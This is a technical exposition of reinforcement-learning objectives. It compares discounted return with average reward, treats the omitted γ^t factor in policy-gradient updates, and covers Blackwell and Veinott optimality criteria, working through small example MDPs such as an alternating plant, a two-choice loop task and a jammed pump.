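The weights could also be chosen independently of the starting distribution and the policy. Naik and colleagues observe that this amounts to evaluating the agent on a different MDP, with the same transitions but another distribution of starting states. Someone has to tell the agent which states count, because it can't learn this from its observations. They accept that such an objective may be useful in some applications, but regard it as an extension of the reinforcement learning framework. The objection that the agent lacks this information does not apply to the start-state objective, because their definition of an MDP includes the starting distribution μ.

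Some people would want other weights. A manufacturer that installs the same controller in thousands of plants already in operation would weight each state by the share of plants in that state on installation day. Solms recommends equal weights when nobody knows what state the system will be in when the policy takes over, and the stationary distribution when the system has been running under the policy for a long time. Solms also suggests mixing the two resulting scores, with more weight on the equal-weight score if the system takes long to settle, but does not specify the proportions.

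Weighting states equally makes the score depend on how the modeller describes the system. With equal weights on A and B, "always 2" scores higher at γ = 0.5. Now suppose the modeller records five varieties of A, which all pay the same and all lead to B. The plant behaves as before, but the varieties of A now have a total weight of 5/6. This is above the threshold of 0.8, so "always 1" scores higher, by 1.22 to 1.17. Weighting by the stationary distribution avoids this problem, because the five varieties share the time that the plant spent in A.

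Naik and colleagues also mention White's 2017 proposal to multiply the stationary distribution by an "interest" in each state. They class the resulting objectives as generalisations of average reward, which is correct in that equal interest in all states gives average reward. But unequal interest changes the stationary weights that the identity depends on, so γ generally matters again. If the engineer is interested only in A, for example, the score is half the discounted value from A, which favours "always 1" at γ = 0.5 and "always 2" at γ = 0.9.

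With a full table, the choice of weights matters much less. Pla and colleagues use a standard method that finds the optimal values by minimising a weighted sum of candidate values, subject to a constraint for each state. Any positive weights work, because one set of values that meets the constraints is the lowest in every state at once. If some weights are zero, π* still has the highest score, but it may share that score with policies that act badly in states the agent never reaches from the weighted ones.

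Arda and Eryilmaz (2026), in *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs*, explain that theorists often use this freedom in proofs about discounted algorithms by choosing a starting distribution μ that covers every state. The discounted share of a state is then at least (1 − γ)μ(s) under any policy, since that is the first term of its series. With 1,000 equally likely starting states and γ = 0.99, each state gets at least 0.001% of the weight. The states that the best policy would visit therefore always get some weight under the algorithm's current policy. This method does not work in proofs about average reward, because the stationary distribution does not depend on where the agent began. Arda and Eryilmaz instead assume that every policy keeps visiting every state.

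A starting distribution chosen to make a proof easier is also part of the objective when the agent can represent only some policies, because the choice of distribution can change which policy is best, as the five varieties of A did.

### Why the best policy may change after one step

Under the start-state objective, an engineer scores each policy once, from the state where the plant begins. If the plant starts in A and γ = 0.5, "always 1" is worth 4/3 and "always 2" is worth 1, so the engineer installs "always 1". A minute later the plant is in B. If the engineer repeats the comparison there with the same discount factor, "always 2" is worth 2 and "always 1" only 2/3, so the engineer would switch to "always 2". Nothing unexpected has happened, since the plant always goes from A to B.

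Economists call such a planned reversal dynamic inconsistency. The claim that it can affect a restricted agent under the start-state objective is inferred from the A and B numbers, not taken from the literature. This effect may seem surprising because geometric discounting is known for avoiding reversals. When one step passes, the weights on all remaining rewards grow by the same factor, 1/γ, so the order of any two future reward streams stays the same.

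The engineer's preferences between streams of reward stay the same here, but the problem arises because each available policy ties the action in B to the action in A. On the first day, the engineer would gladly run action 1 for a minute and then install "always 2", because that plan is worth 1 + 0.5 · 2 = 2, more than the 4/3 from "always 1". Choosing again every minute would be better still, since it would produce π*, which takes action 1 in A and action 2 in B and has a value of 7/3.

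This holds in general because, as in the tabular case, always following whichever policy has the highest value from the current state cannot lower the value from any state. Switching policies later is therefore never worse than keeping to the earlier plan. Under hyperbolic discounting it can be worse, and a person may gain by committing to a plan in advance. In the A and B plant, by contrast, committing to a plan causes the loss.

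The conflict matters when someone must install one policy permanently. The choice then depends on whether the plant is in A or B when the policy is installed, although the two futures are the same apart from that first minute. This is a more precise version of the objection that discounting favours early life. Average reward gives "always 2" in both cases.

Dewanto and Gallagher, using a term from Altman (1999), call a policy uniformly optimal if it is best for all initial states. The engineer never has a reason to switch from such a policy, because any state the plant reaches later is another possible initial state. With a full table, π* is uniformly optimal for every γ. In a unichain MDP, an average-optimal policy is also uniformly optimal, even when the agent can represent only some policies, because each policy has the same average reward from every state. But the best restricted policy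 under the start-state objective may be optimal only for the initial distribution it was chosen for. Dewanto and Gallagher call this a relaxation of the older requirement, and the reversal in the A and B plant is one drawback of relaxing it.

A controller that remembers the last action and reward also avoids the reversal, because it can act as π* does from the second minute on. The best first guess still depends on the starting weights, but someone who reconsiders later would have no reason to replace the controller. Switching from the start-state objective to average reward raises this plant's long-run reward from 0.5 to 0.75 a minute, while adding memory raises it to 1.25 under either objective.

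## What discounted learning algorithms maximise

If each state's discounted value is weighted by the share of time a policy spends there, the weighted average ranks policies exactly as average reward does, whatever the discount factor. Naik and colleagues argue that this does not mean every algorithm built on discounted values maximises average reward, because the common algorithms never compute that weighted average.

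Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a), for each state and action, of the discounted value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step, it moves the estimate towards the reward received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. The agent is greedy, meaning that it takes the action with the highest estimate in its current state, apart from occasional random actions for exploration. In its update, Sarsa uses the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next instead of the highest one. Both algorithms compare actions one state at a time, and the comparison doesn't depend on the share of time a policy spends in each state.

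### The two-choice task

Naik and colleagues illustrate the difference with a continuing task in which the agent has a choice only in state 0. Going left gives a reward of 1 immediately, and going right gives a reward of 2 later. If each choice starts a five-step loop back to state 0, with the left loop's reward on its first step and the right loop's on its last, the average reward per step is 0.2 for the left loop and 0.4 for the right.

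The discounted values from state 0 are

left: 1 + γ⁵ + γ¹⁰ + … = 1/(1 − γ⁵)

right: 2γ⁴ + 2γ⁹ + 2γ¹⁴ + … = 2γ⁴/(1 − γ⁵).

A greedy agent goes right only if 2γ⁴ is greater than 1, which requires γ above about 0.841. This assumes that the reward of 2 arrives on the fifth step, which fits the wording "after five time steps" in Naik and colleagues' caption. The first step's reward is not discounted, so a reward on the fifth step is multiplied by γ four times. If it were multiplied by γ five times, the threshold would be about 0.871.

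At γ = 0.8, the values along the two loops are as follows.

| Steps since state 0 | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.49 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 2.38 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 2.98 |
| Average | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The averages in the last row equal the average rewards divided by 1 − γ, as the identity implies, and are higher for going right. But the agent chooses at state 0, the only point where the left loop has the higher value.

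Tabular Q-learning solves the discounted problem it is given here, since going left is the discounted-optimal policy at γ = 0.8. Changing γ changes that problem, and in his lecture Naik shows the best policy switching from left at γ = 0 to right at γ = 0.9. The description of γ as a mere tuning parameter applies to a different kind of algorithm, which estimates discounted values and then maximises their average under the stationary distribution. Naik and colleagues mention such an algorithm only as a possibility.

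### Where policy improvement breaks down

With a table, greedy choices work because of the policy improvement theorem. Let Qπ(s, a) be the discounted value of taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards. Suppose a new policy π′ satisfies

Σ π′(a | s) · Qπ(s, a) ≥ Vγ(π, s) for every state s,

where the sum runs over the actions. Then Vγ(π′, s) ≥ Vγ(π, s) for every state s.

Under this condition, following π′ for one step and then returning to π is at least as good as following π throughout. Applying this repeatedly, as in the earlier argument for combined policies, proves the result.

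A greedy policy always meets the condition, since the best action in a state is worth at least as much as the average of the actions π takes there. This is why an agent with a table can reach π* through greedy changes.

Naik's statement that the theorem fails under function approximation needs a qualification. The theorem still holds for any two policies, but a restricted agent may have no new policy that meets its condition in every state. For example, in the plant that alternates between A and B, a controller that cannot tell the two states apart might start from "always 1" at γ = 0.5. In A, action 1 is then worth 4/3 and action 2 is worth 1/3. In B, action 1 is worth 2/3 and action 2 is worth 13/6. The greedy policy takes action 1 in A and action 2 in B, which the controller cannot do. Any shift towards action 2 applies in both states, so it breaks the condition in A.

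An algorithm that treats the two states as one will still pick an action. If it averages each action's values over the two states, weighted by the time spent in each, action 1 scores 1 and action 2 scores 1.25, so the controller switches to "always 2". The switch raises the value from B but lowers the value from A. In other tasks, the switch would also change how often each state occurs, so the average that justified it might no longer be correct.

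Some algorithms rely on a weaker guarantee that requires only an average gain across states. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2020) gives the version behind Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). The start-state objective rises by at least the expected one-step gain, weighted by the old policy's discounted visits to each state, minus a penalty for how far the policy has moved. The penalty contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99, so it guarantees improvement only when the policy changes very little.

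### The missing γ^t

Policy-gradient methods give up on improving every state and try to raise a single score. The policy depends on parameters θ, and each update moves θ in the direction in which the score rises fastest. For the start-state objective J, that direction is

∇J = E[ Σ γ^t · ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Qγ(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where the sum runs over the steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The factor ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in the parameters that makes the chosen action more likely, and Qγ is the discounted value of that action under the current policy.

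Discounting enters this formula twice. Inside Qγ, it reduces later rewards to their worth at the moment of the action. The outer γ^t then reduces that worth to what it was at the start. Most implementations keep the first discount and drop the second, which gives

U = E[ Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Qγ(sₜ, aₜ) ].

In a continuing task this sum never ends, so U stands for its average per step. Zhang and colleagues describe the omission as a mismatch between the critic, which estimates values using a discount factor below one, and the actor, which adjusts the policy using a discount factor of one.

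There is a practical reason to drop the factor γ^t. At γ = 0.99, it is about 0.00004 by step 1,000, so an agent that followed the true gradient in a continuing task, where it starts only once, would soon almost stop learning. The gradient puts nearly all its weight on the beginning of the agent's life because the start-state objective does, which is Naik and colleagues' complaint about that objective.

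Omitting the outer discount is nearly universal and seldom acknowledged. Nota and Thomas (*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, 2019) reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular software library. All eight left out the outer discount, but only one of the accompanying papers drew attention to this, and two made false statements about the gradient.

Dropping the factor can change which policy the agent learns. If the A and B plant starts in A and γ = 0.5, the start-state objective is 1 + p/3, where p is the probability of action 1. Following the true gradient therefore raises p and leads to "always 1". The common update gives equal weight to action 1's gain of 1 in A and its loss of 1.5 in B, so it lowers p and leads to "always 2", the policy with the highest average reward.

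### An update that need not be a gradient

Nota and Thomas proved that the common update need not be the gradient of any function.

Their example is an episode with two decisions. In the first state, action 1 leads to the second state and action 2 gives no reward. In the second state, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives none. Let x and y be the probabilities of choosing action 1 in the first and second states, each set by its own parameter. The discounted value is γxy, so its slope is γy in x and γx in y. The common update drops the outer discount, which removes a factor of γ from the second slope only, because the second decision happens at t = 1. It therefore uses slopes of γy and x.

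If some function had these slopes, it would rise by the same total along every route between two points. Start at x = 0 and y = 0. Raising x to 1 first gains nothing, because y is 0, and then raising y to 1 gains 1. Raising y to 1 first also gains nothing, because x is 0, and then raising x to 1 gains γ. These totals differ when γ is below one, so no such function exists. Nota and Thomas's proof compares second derivatives instead. For any smooth function, the rate at which the x slope changes with y must equal the rate at which the y slope changes with x, and here the rates are γ and 1.

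They also show where the problem comes from in general. The common update equals a weighted sum of the gradients of the state values, with weights that depend on how often the policy visits each state. Changing the policy also changes these weights, but the update omits this effect.

In a revision dated October 2026, Nota and Thomas limit the theorem to episodic tasks with exact values and updates summed over whole episodes. Under these conditions, it shows that the update is not the gradient of any objective in some MDPs. It does not show this for all MDPs. In one-step episodes, for example, the outer discount is always 1, so dropping it makes no difference. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) cited their result as showing that the update is not the gradient of any objective, which is too strong as a general statement.

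An update can also lead to a good policy without being a gradient. In the example with two decisions, γy and x are positive whenever both probabilities are positive, so the common update raises both probabilities and approaches the best policy.

Nota and Thomas's other counterexample shows real harm. The agent's policy has a single parameter, so it takes action 1 with the same probability p in every state. The discount factor γ is 0. On the first step, action 1 pays 1 and action 2 pays −1. On the second step, action 1 pays −2 and leads to a reward of 100, while action 2 pays 2 and leads to a reward of −100. Always taking action 1 earns 99 in total, and always taking action 2 earns −99.

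Because γ is 0, the values in the update include only the immediate reward. The first step contributes 2p(1 − p) in favour of action 1, and the second contributes 4p(1 − p) against it. Their sum is negative whenever 0 < p < 1, so the exact expected update drives p towards 0. This limiting policy is the worst possible by both the undiscounted total and the discounted value, which is −1 instead of 1. Restoring γ^t would give the second step a weight of 0, so the update would raise p.

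The same failure can occur in a continuing task. If the end of each episode leads back to its beginning, always taking action 1 gives an average reward of 33 and always taking action 2 gives −33. The agent visits the first and second steps equally often, so the update still drives the average reward towards −33. This example uses an extreme discount factor of 0, but Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist at 0.99 and above when the horizon is long enough. They add that function approximation and hidden state regularly force an agent to share one policy between states.

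### The average-reward gradient in discounted terms

In a continuing task, there is an exact formula for the gap between the common update and the gradient of average reward. The averaging identity gives g = (1 − γ) Σ d(s) V(s), where V(s) is the discounted value and d is the stationary distribution. Both d and V change with the parameters, so the product rule gives two terms:

∇g = (1 − γ) Σ d(s) ∇V(s) + (1 − γ) Σ V(s) ∇d(s).

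The first term is the common update. To see this, differentiate the Bellman equation:

∇V(s) = Σ ∇π(a | s) · Qγ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) ∇V(s′).

Weighting by d(s) and summing over the states turns the first part of the right-hand side into U. Because d is stationary, the second part becomes γ Σ d(s) ∇V(s). So (1 − γ) Σ d(s) ∇V(s) = U, and

∇g = U + (1 − γ) Σ V(s) ∇d(s).

Dewanto and Gallagher credit this formula to Morimura and colleagues (2010) and explain that reinforcement learning methods typically ignore the second term because ∇d is hard to estimate. This gradient describes how a small change in the policy shifts the share of time spent in each state, and the agent does not know the transition probabilities that determine those shares.

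Without the second term, the update accounts for consequences only through the discounted values in Qγ, so it undervalues a policy that leads to good states slowly. In the two-choice task, let p be the probability of going right. The average reward is (1 + p)/5, so its slope is 0.2 at every p. The common update is (2γ⁴ − 1)/5, and the missing term is 2(1 − γ⁴)/5.

| γ | Common update | Missing term | Slope of average reward |
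|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.175 | 0.375 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | −0.036 | 0.236 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.062 | 0.138 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.184 | 0.016 | 0.2 |

Below γ = 0.841, the common update lowers average reward by pushing the agent towards the left loop, as Q-learning does.

The missing second term shrinks as γ approaches one. For a policy with a single average reward g, each state's discounted value is then roughly g/(1 − γ) plus the state's bias. The constant g/(1 − γ) cancels out of the second term because the shares of time spent in each state always add up to 1, so any increase in one state's share is offset by decreases in others. The second term is therefore about 1 − γ times a sum involving the biases. Dewanto and Gallagher accordingly describe the first term alone as a close approximation when γ is close to one.

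The second term is zero if the policy does not affect how often each state occurs. The A and B plant spends half its time in each state under every policy, so its common update equals the gradient of average reward at any discount factor. Thomas (2014), in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, had argued that several popular discounted methods were biased in a way that made them better suited to average reward. Zhang and colleagues note that this argument relies on the strong assumption that the state distribution does not depend on the policy. Most agents act in order to reach better states, so the assumption rarely holds. The paper that introduced Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), one of the eight algorithms in the review, nevertheless cited Thomas for a general claim that discounted policy gradients optimise average reward. Nota and Thomas say that the 2014 analysis does not establish this.

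### When the common update still works

The common update thus maximises no single objective across all tasks. It maximises average reward in the A and B plant, but in the two-choice task at γ = 0.8 it leads to the policy with the highest discounted value and the lower average reward. In Nota and Thomas's second example, it ends at the policy that is worst in both discounted value and average reward.

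Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* that, with a tabular policy, the common update, which omits γ^t, still converges to the highest discounted return from the start state. They assume that updates are exact expectations, that the starting distribution covers every state and, in continuing tasks, that every policy keeps visiting every state without a fixed period. Each state has its own parameters, so the share of time spent in a state changes the size of the step there but not its direction, and every step favours actions with higher discounted values. Under these assumptions, a tabular agent reaches the discounted-optimal values whether or not its update includes γ^t.

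The omission can still affect the speed of learning. For softmax policies with a single best action in each state, Wang and colleagues calculate the ratio of the error left by the common update to the error left by the correct one, after many updates of the same step size. The ratio is the discounted share divided by the ordinary share, averaged over states, with both shares measured under the optimal policy. If a task has two states with discounted shares of 0.6 and 0.4 and ordinary shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the ratio is (0.6/0.9 + 0.4/0.1)/2, or about 2.3, so the common update leaves more than twice the error. If the two sets of shares are swapped, the ratio is about 0.9, and the common update is slightly faster.

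For restricted policies, Wang and colleagues prove a weaker result. The difference between the two directions shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ. If the objective is also smooth enough, the true gradient repeatedly comes within a similar distance of zero while the agent follows the common update. This does not guarantee that the agent finds the best representable policy, because the gradient may also be near zero at a mediocre policy that no small change improves.

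Researchers have also tried to correct the update. The simplest correction is to restore the factor γ^t, but *Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods* (2023) argues that this lacks theoretical support when the agent learns from batches of past steps. The paper's method instead samples states as usual and multiplies each update by a correction for the difference between the sampled and discounted state distributions. Wang and colleagues note that this method has lower variance than weighting by γ^t, though the agent has to train an extra network to estimate the correction.

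The correction may not always be desirable. Zhang and colleagues split the common update into the true discounted gradient, with weight γ^t, and a remainder with weight 1 − γ^t. They suggest that the remainder helps a neural network learn useful features from later experience, and in their tests restoring γ^t often made results worse even when measured by discounted return. They add that if the designer's real goal is undiscounted reward, omitting the discount from the actor is correct and the bias comes from the critic. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* likewise treats the common update as a biased approximation to the undiscounted gradient.

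A critic with incomplete state information can bias the actor's updates even when the discounting is correct. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) analyses this in a controller with one adjustable parameter. When the critic receives the full state, the actor follows the true gradient, and the parameter settles where that gradient is zero. When the critic cannot distinguish some of the underlying states, the parameter settles elsewhere or, in the limit of continuous time, never settles, because the expected update never changes sign. Restoring γ^t would not fix this, because the error comes from the critic's incomplete state information.

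## The limit as the discount factor approaches one

Discounted value is approximately g/(1 − γ) plus the bias, which also matters for the choice of objective. If every large enough γ gave the same best policy, a designer with no discount rate in mind could use any such γ, and the choice between discounted return and average reward would matter much less.

### Splitting the discounted value

Take a policy π and a starting state s, and write the expected reward at step t as the average g plus an excess xₜ. The constant part has a discounted sum of g/(1 − γ), so

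Vγ(π, s) = g/(1 − γ) + x₀ + γx₁ + γ²x₂ + …

As γ approaches one, the discounted sum of the excesses approaches the bias b. So

Vγ(π, s) = g(π, s)/(1 − γ) + b(π, s) + e(γ),

where the remainder e(γ) shrinks to zero as γ approaches one.

In the plant that alternates between A and B, "always 2" earns 1.5 in B and nothing in A, an average of 0.75. Starting from B, the reward minus this average alternates between +0.75 and −0.75. The running total of these differences alternates between 0.75 and 0, so the bias of B is their average, 0.375. Starting from A, the signs are reversed and the bias is −0.375. The exact discounted value from B is 1.5/(1 − γ²), which splits as follows.

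| γ | 0.75/(1 − γ) | Bias | Remainder | Value from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 0.375 | 0.020 | 7.895 |
| 0.99 | 75 | 0.375 | 0.002 | 75.377 |

As γ approaches one, the average-reward term grows without limit while the bias stays fixed, so any difference in average eventually outweighs any difference in bias. The remainder is zero for the two warehouse contracts, so the value of contract A is exactly 1/(1 − γ) + 9 and that of contract B is exactly 2/(1 − γ) − 2. B's average is higher by 1 and its bias is lower by 11, so B ranks higher once the effective horizon exceeds 11, which corresponds to the earlier threshold of γ = 10/11.

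Dewanto and Gallagher trace this three-part form to Blackwell's 1962 paper and the full series to Veinott in 1969. The full series is simplest in terms of the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 5.3% at γ = 0.95:

Vγ = (1 + ρ) · ( g/ρ + b + ρv₁ + ρ²v₂ + … ).

This is a Laurent expansion, because it contains a negative power of ρ. The coefficients v₁, v₂ and so on are fixed numbers for each policy and state. For "always 2" from B, v₁ is −0.1875. These coefficients affect the ranking near γ = 1 only when two policies tie on both average reward and bias.

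### Why one policy stays best

A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it has the highest discounted value from every state for all discount factors close enough to one. Blackwell proved that every finite MDP has such a policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) outline a short proof in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*.

For a fixed policy, the discounted values solve a system of linear equations, one per state. Cramer's rule, a standard formula for such systems, gives each value as a ratio of two determinants, and here each determinant is a polynomial in γ. For the data centre,

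V(cool) = (1 − 0.5γ) / [ (1 − γ)(1 − 0.4γ) ],

which is 8.59 at γ = 0.9, as before.

The difference between two policies' values from the same state is then also a ratio of polynomials in γ. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many points, so the order of two policies from a given state can change only finitely often. Because a finite MDP has finitely many states and deterministic policies, there is a discount factor below one above which none of these orders change. With a tabular representation, some deterministic policy is optimal from every state at any given γ above that point. That policy stays optimal at every larger γ below one, so it is Blackwell-optimal.

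The same reasoning divides the range of γ into finitely many intervals, each with a policy that is optimal throughout it. Dewanto and Gallagher credit this observation to Smallwood (1966). The two-choice task has two intervals: "left" is best when γ is below 0.841, and "right" is best when γ is above it. The last interval can begin extremely close to one.

A Blackwell-optimal policy is also average-optimal. Its discounted value is at least as high as any other policy's for every γ close enough to one, and this remains true when both values are multiplied by 1 − γ. As γ approaches one, these scaled values converge to the policies' average rewards. Grand-Clément and Petrik recommend Blackwell optimality for environments with no natural or known discount factor. It suits the designer Naik and colleagues have in mind, who has no reason to prefer a particular γ, and it is defined entirely by discounted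 values.

The proof needs a finite set of policies, which some objectives don't allow. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, study an objective that accounts for risk as well as expected reward. Its discounted-optimal policy may use a different rule at every step, and there are infinitely many such policies. A weaker result holds if every action can lead from any state to any other in a single step. For any step n, if γ is close enough to one, the rule that the discounted-optimal policy uses at step n is optimal for the long-run average version of the problem when used at every step. How close γ must be can depend on n.

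### Rewards that average reward ignores

An average-optimal policy need not be Blackwell-optimal. Suppose a firm is closing down and has two machines to sell. It can sell one today and one tomorrow, for rewards of 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on, or sell both today, for 2, 0, 0 and so on. Both plans have a total reward of 2 and an average reward of 0. Their discounted values are 1 + γ and 2, so only selling both today is Blackwell-optimal.

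Giving the machines away would also have an average reward of 0, since no finite stretch of rewards affects the average. For this reason, *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2026) calls average reward "often too asymptotic".

Veinott filled the gap between average reward and Blackwell optimality with a ladder of criteria. For n = −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on, a policy π* is n-discount optimal if

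lim (1 − γ)^(−n) · [ Vγ(π*, s) − Vγ(π, s) ] ≥ 0

for every policy π and state s, where the limit is taken as γ approaches one. At n = −1, the formula multiplies the difference in value by 1 − γ, which leaves the difference in average reward, so the criterion is average optimality. At n = 0, it uses the difference itself. An average-optimal policy then passes only if no other average-optimal policy has a higher bias in any state, and theorists call such a policy bias-optimal. At n = 1, the formula divides by 1 − γ, which magnifies differences too small to appear in the bias. Each criterion implies all the ones below it.

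| What the firm does | Rewards | Discounted value | Fails first at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the machines and pays for storage | 0, −1, −1, −1, … | −γ/(1 − γ) | n = −1 |
| Gives both away | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 0 | n = 0 |
| Sells one a day | 1, 1, 0, 0, … | 1 + γ | n = 1 |
| Sells both today | 2, 0, 0, 0, … | 2 | never |

Criteria with higher values of n distinguish reward sequences by finer differences in timing. The sequences 1, 0, 1 and 0, 2, 0 have the same total reward and the same average timing, but the discounted return of the first is higher by (1 − γ)², a difference that only criteria with n ≥ 2 capture.

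A policy that is n-discount optimal for every n is Blackwell-optimal. Veinott showed that in a finite MDP, optimality at n equal to the number of states is enough to guarantee this. *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) reduces the required n to the order of √(N(1 + log W)), where N is the number of states and the rewards are integers with absolute value at most W. The result covers a class of two-player games that includes MDPs as the one-player case.

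An agent that has to learn the rewards and transitions from experience faces a further difficulty. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* uses the standard pair of optimality equations,

g(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) g(s′)

g(s) + b(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s′) ].

A policy is Bellman optimal if its own average and bias satisfy both equations, and any such policy has the highest possible average. For each criterion on the ladder, Boone and Tuynman construct a learning algorithm whose probability of returning a wrong policy tends to zero as data accumulate. But for every n, an algorithm is guaranteed to stop after finitely many samples only if the MDP has exactly one Bellman optimal policy.

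For the closing firm, selling one machine a day and selling both today satisfy the equations equally well. If the firm learns prices from noisy samples, it cannot prove from any finite number of them that the two totals are exactly equal. If selling one a day brought in 0.0001 more in total, it would be the Blackwell-optimal plan. The highest criteria can therefore depend on ties that a learning agent cannot confirm.

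### How much timing should matter

Whether to go beyond average reward, and how far, depends on what the designer wants. Jonsson (2017), in *On Permutations and Equity Among Generations*, asked which preferences between streams of rewards lead to these criteria. He makes three assumptions:

1. Raising some rewards and lowering none makes a stream better.
2. Adding the same stream to both sides of a comparison does not change the result.
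3. Delaying a stream by one step makes no difference if the decision maker receives the stream's long-run average as compensation during that step.

Jonsson proves that anyone who accepts all three must rank the streams produced by stationary policies exactly as the n = 0 criterion does.

Average reward violates the first assumption because it ranks selling the machines no higher than giving them away. Discounting with a fixed γ violates the third. The stream 2, 0, 0, … has an average of 0, so under the third assumption, delaying it by a day requires no compensation. But the delay lowers its discounted value by 2(1 − γ). Blackwell optimality also conflicts with the third assumption, because it ranks a payment of 2 today above the same payment tomorrow.

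Blackwell optimality thus retains a slight time preference. Among plans with the same average and total reward, it favours those with earlier rewards, but it never favours a lower total because the rewards come sooner. Someone who does not care about timing would stop at n = 0 and be indifferent between the firm's two ways of selling.

The n = 0 criterion can also be defined without discounting. This definition takes one policy's total reward minus another's at the end of day 1, day 2, day 3 and so on, and averages these differences over more and more days. The first policy is at least as good as the second if this average does not stay below zero in the limit. Veinott proposed the criterion, and Denardo and Miller (1968), in *An Optimality Condition for Discrete Dynamic Programming with no Discounting*, confirmed his conjecture that some stationary policy is always optimal under it. Jonsson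 proved that it agrees with the n = 0 criterion on stationary policies. A critic of discounting who finds average reward too coarse can therefore refine it without using γ.

### Two ways of taking the limit

People often describe average reward as discounting with γ taken to one, which could mean either of two calculations. One is to take the limit of (1 − γ)Vγ for each policy, which is that policy's average reward, and then pick the policy with the highest limit. The other is to find the best policy at each γ and then track how it changes as γ approaches one.

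For the closing firm, the first calculation leaves three plans tied at an average of 0, while the second gives "sell both today" at every γ. In a finite MDP with a full table, the second calculation always gives a Blackwell-optimal policy, which is also optimal under the first. A similar result can hold with infinitely many states. Hordijk shows in *Regenerative Markov decision models* that if a process with countably many states keeps returning to one fixed state, limits of discounted-optimal rules are bias-optimal.

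The second calculation can fail completely when the agent cannot see the state. *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation* (Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, 2002) contains an example, restated here as a pump that starts out jammed. At each step the operator either resets the pump or runs it. A reset earns nothing and frees a jammed pump with probability 1/2. A run earns 1 if the pump is free and 0 if it is jammed. A free pump stays free, and the operator never sees the pump's condition or its earnings.

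If the operator can count steps, the best plan at any given γ is to reset the pump some number of times, N, and run it forever after. Multiplied by 1 − γ to put it on a per-step scale, this plan's discounted value is γ^N · (1 − 2^(−N)). A controller without memory can only reset with a fixed probability q at every step, and its value on the same scale is

(1 − q) · γq / [ 2(1 − γ) + γq ].

Maximising the two formulas gives the following.

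| γ | Best number of resets | Value per step | Best q without memory | Value per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 6 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| 0.999 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| Limit of the best policies | reset forever | 0 | never reset | 0 |

As γ approaches one, the best number of resets grows without bound, so the plans converge to resetting forever, which earns nothing. For the controller without memory, the best q shrinks towards zero, so the policies converge to running a jammed pump forever, which also earns nothing. In both cases the best attainable value approaches its upper bound of 1, even though the limiting policy is the worst possible.

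Comparing averages directly avoids this. The controller without memory has an average of 1 − q for every q above zero, so its average approaches 1 as q shrinks. At q = 0, the average drops to 0. Grand-Clément and Petrik warn that average reward can change discontinuously with the policy, as it does here. Because of this drop, no controller without memory attains the highest average.

An operator who can count steps can attain an average reward of exactly 1, for example by resetting at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The pump is then certain to come free eventually, and the share of steps spent on resets falls to zero.

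Even this plan is not Blackwell-optimal, because at some point the operator runs the pump and then resets it. Swapping those two actions puts the run after the reset, when the pump is more likely to be free, and changes nothing later. The swap therefore raises the discounted value when γ is close enough to one. Only two kinds of plan never have a run followed by a reset. One is to reset forever, which earns nothing. The other is to reset N times and then run forever, which is worse than resetting N + 1 times and then running forever when γ is close enough to one. So no plan is Blackwell-optimal, and Rosenberg and colleagues show that randomising does not help.

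### What survives when policies are restricted

The limit resolves some of the conflicts between states that Naik and colleagues object to. In the original A and B plant, "always 2", which has the higher average, is best from both states once γ exceeds 2/3. The expansion shows that the same happens in any unichain MDP where the agent can represent only finitely many policies and one of them has a strictly higher average reward than the rest. That policy's advantage in average reward is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), so for γ close enough to one it outweighs every difference in bias, whatever the starting state.

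One can answer the claim that a restricted agent has no best policy under discounting by choosing γ so large that the discounted ranking puts the policy with the highest average reward first. Because this answer depends on agreement with average reward, it does not show that the discounted sum is a separate goal worth having.

The reply also fails when averages tie, as in the variant of the plant where action 2 gives a reward of 1 in B instead of 1.5. "Always 1" then has a bias of 0.25 in A and −0.25 in B, and "always 2" has the reverse. The discounted return from A is higher under "always 1" by 1/(1 + γ), and the return from B is higher under "always 2" by the same amount, so the conflict remains at every γ. All the representable policies are average-optimal, but none is bias-optimal or Blackwell-optimal. However, using the wrong one of these two policies loses only 1 unit of reward at most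 over the plant's entire future.

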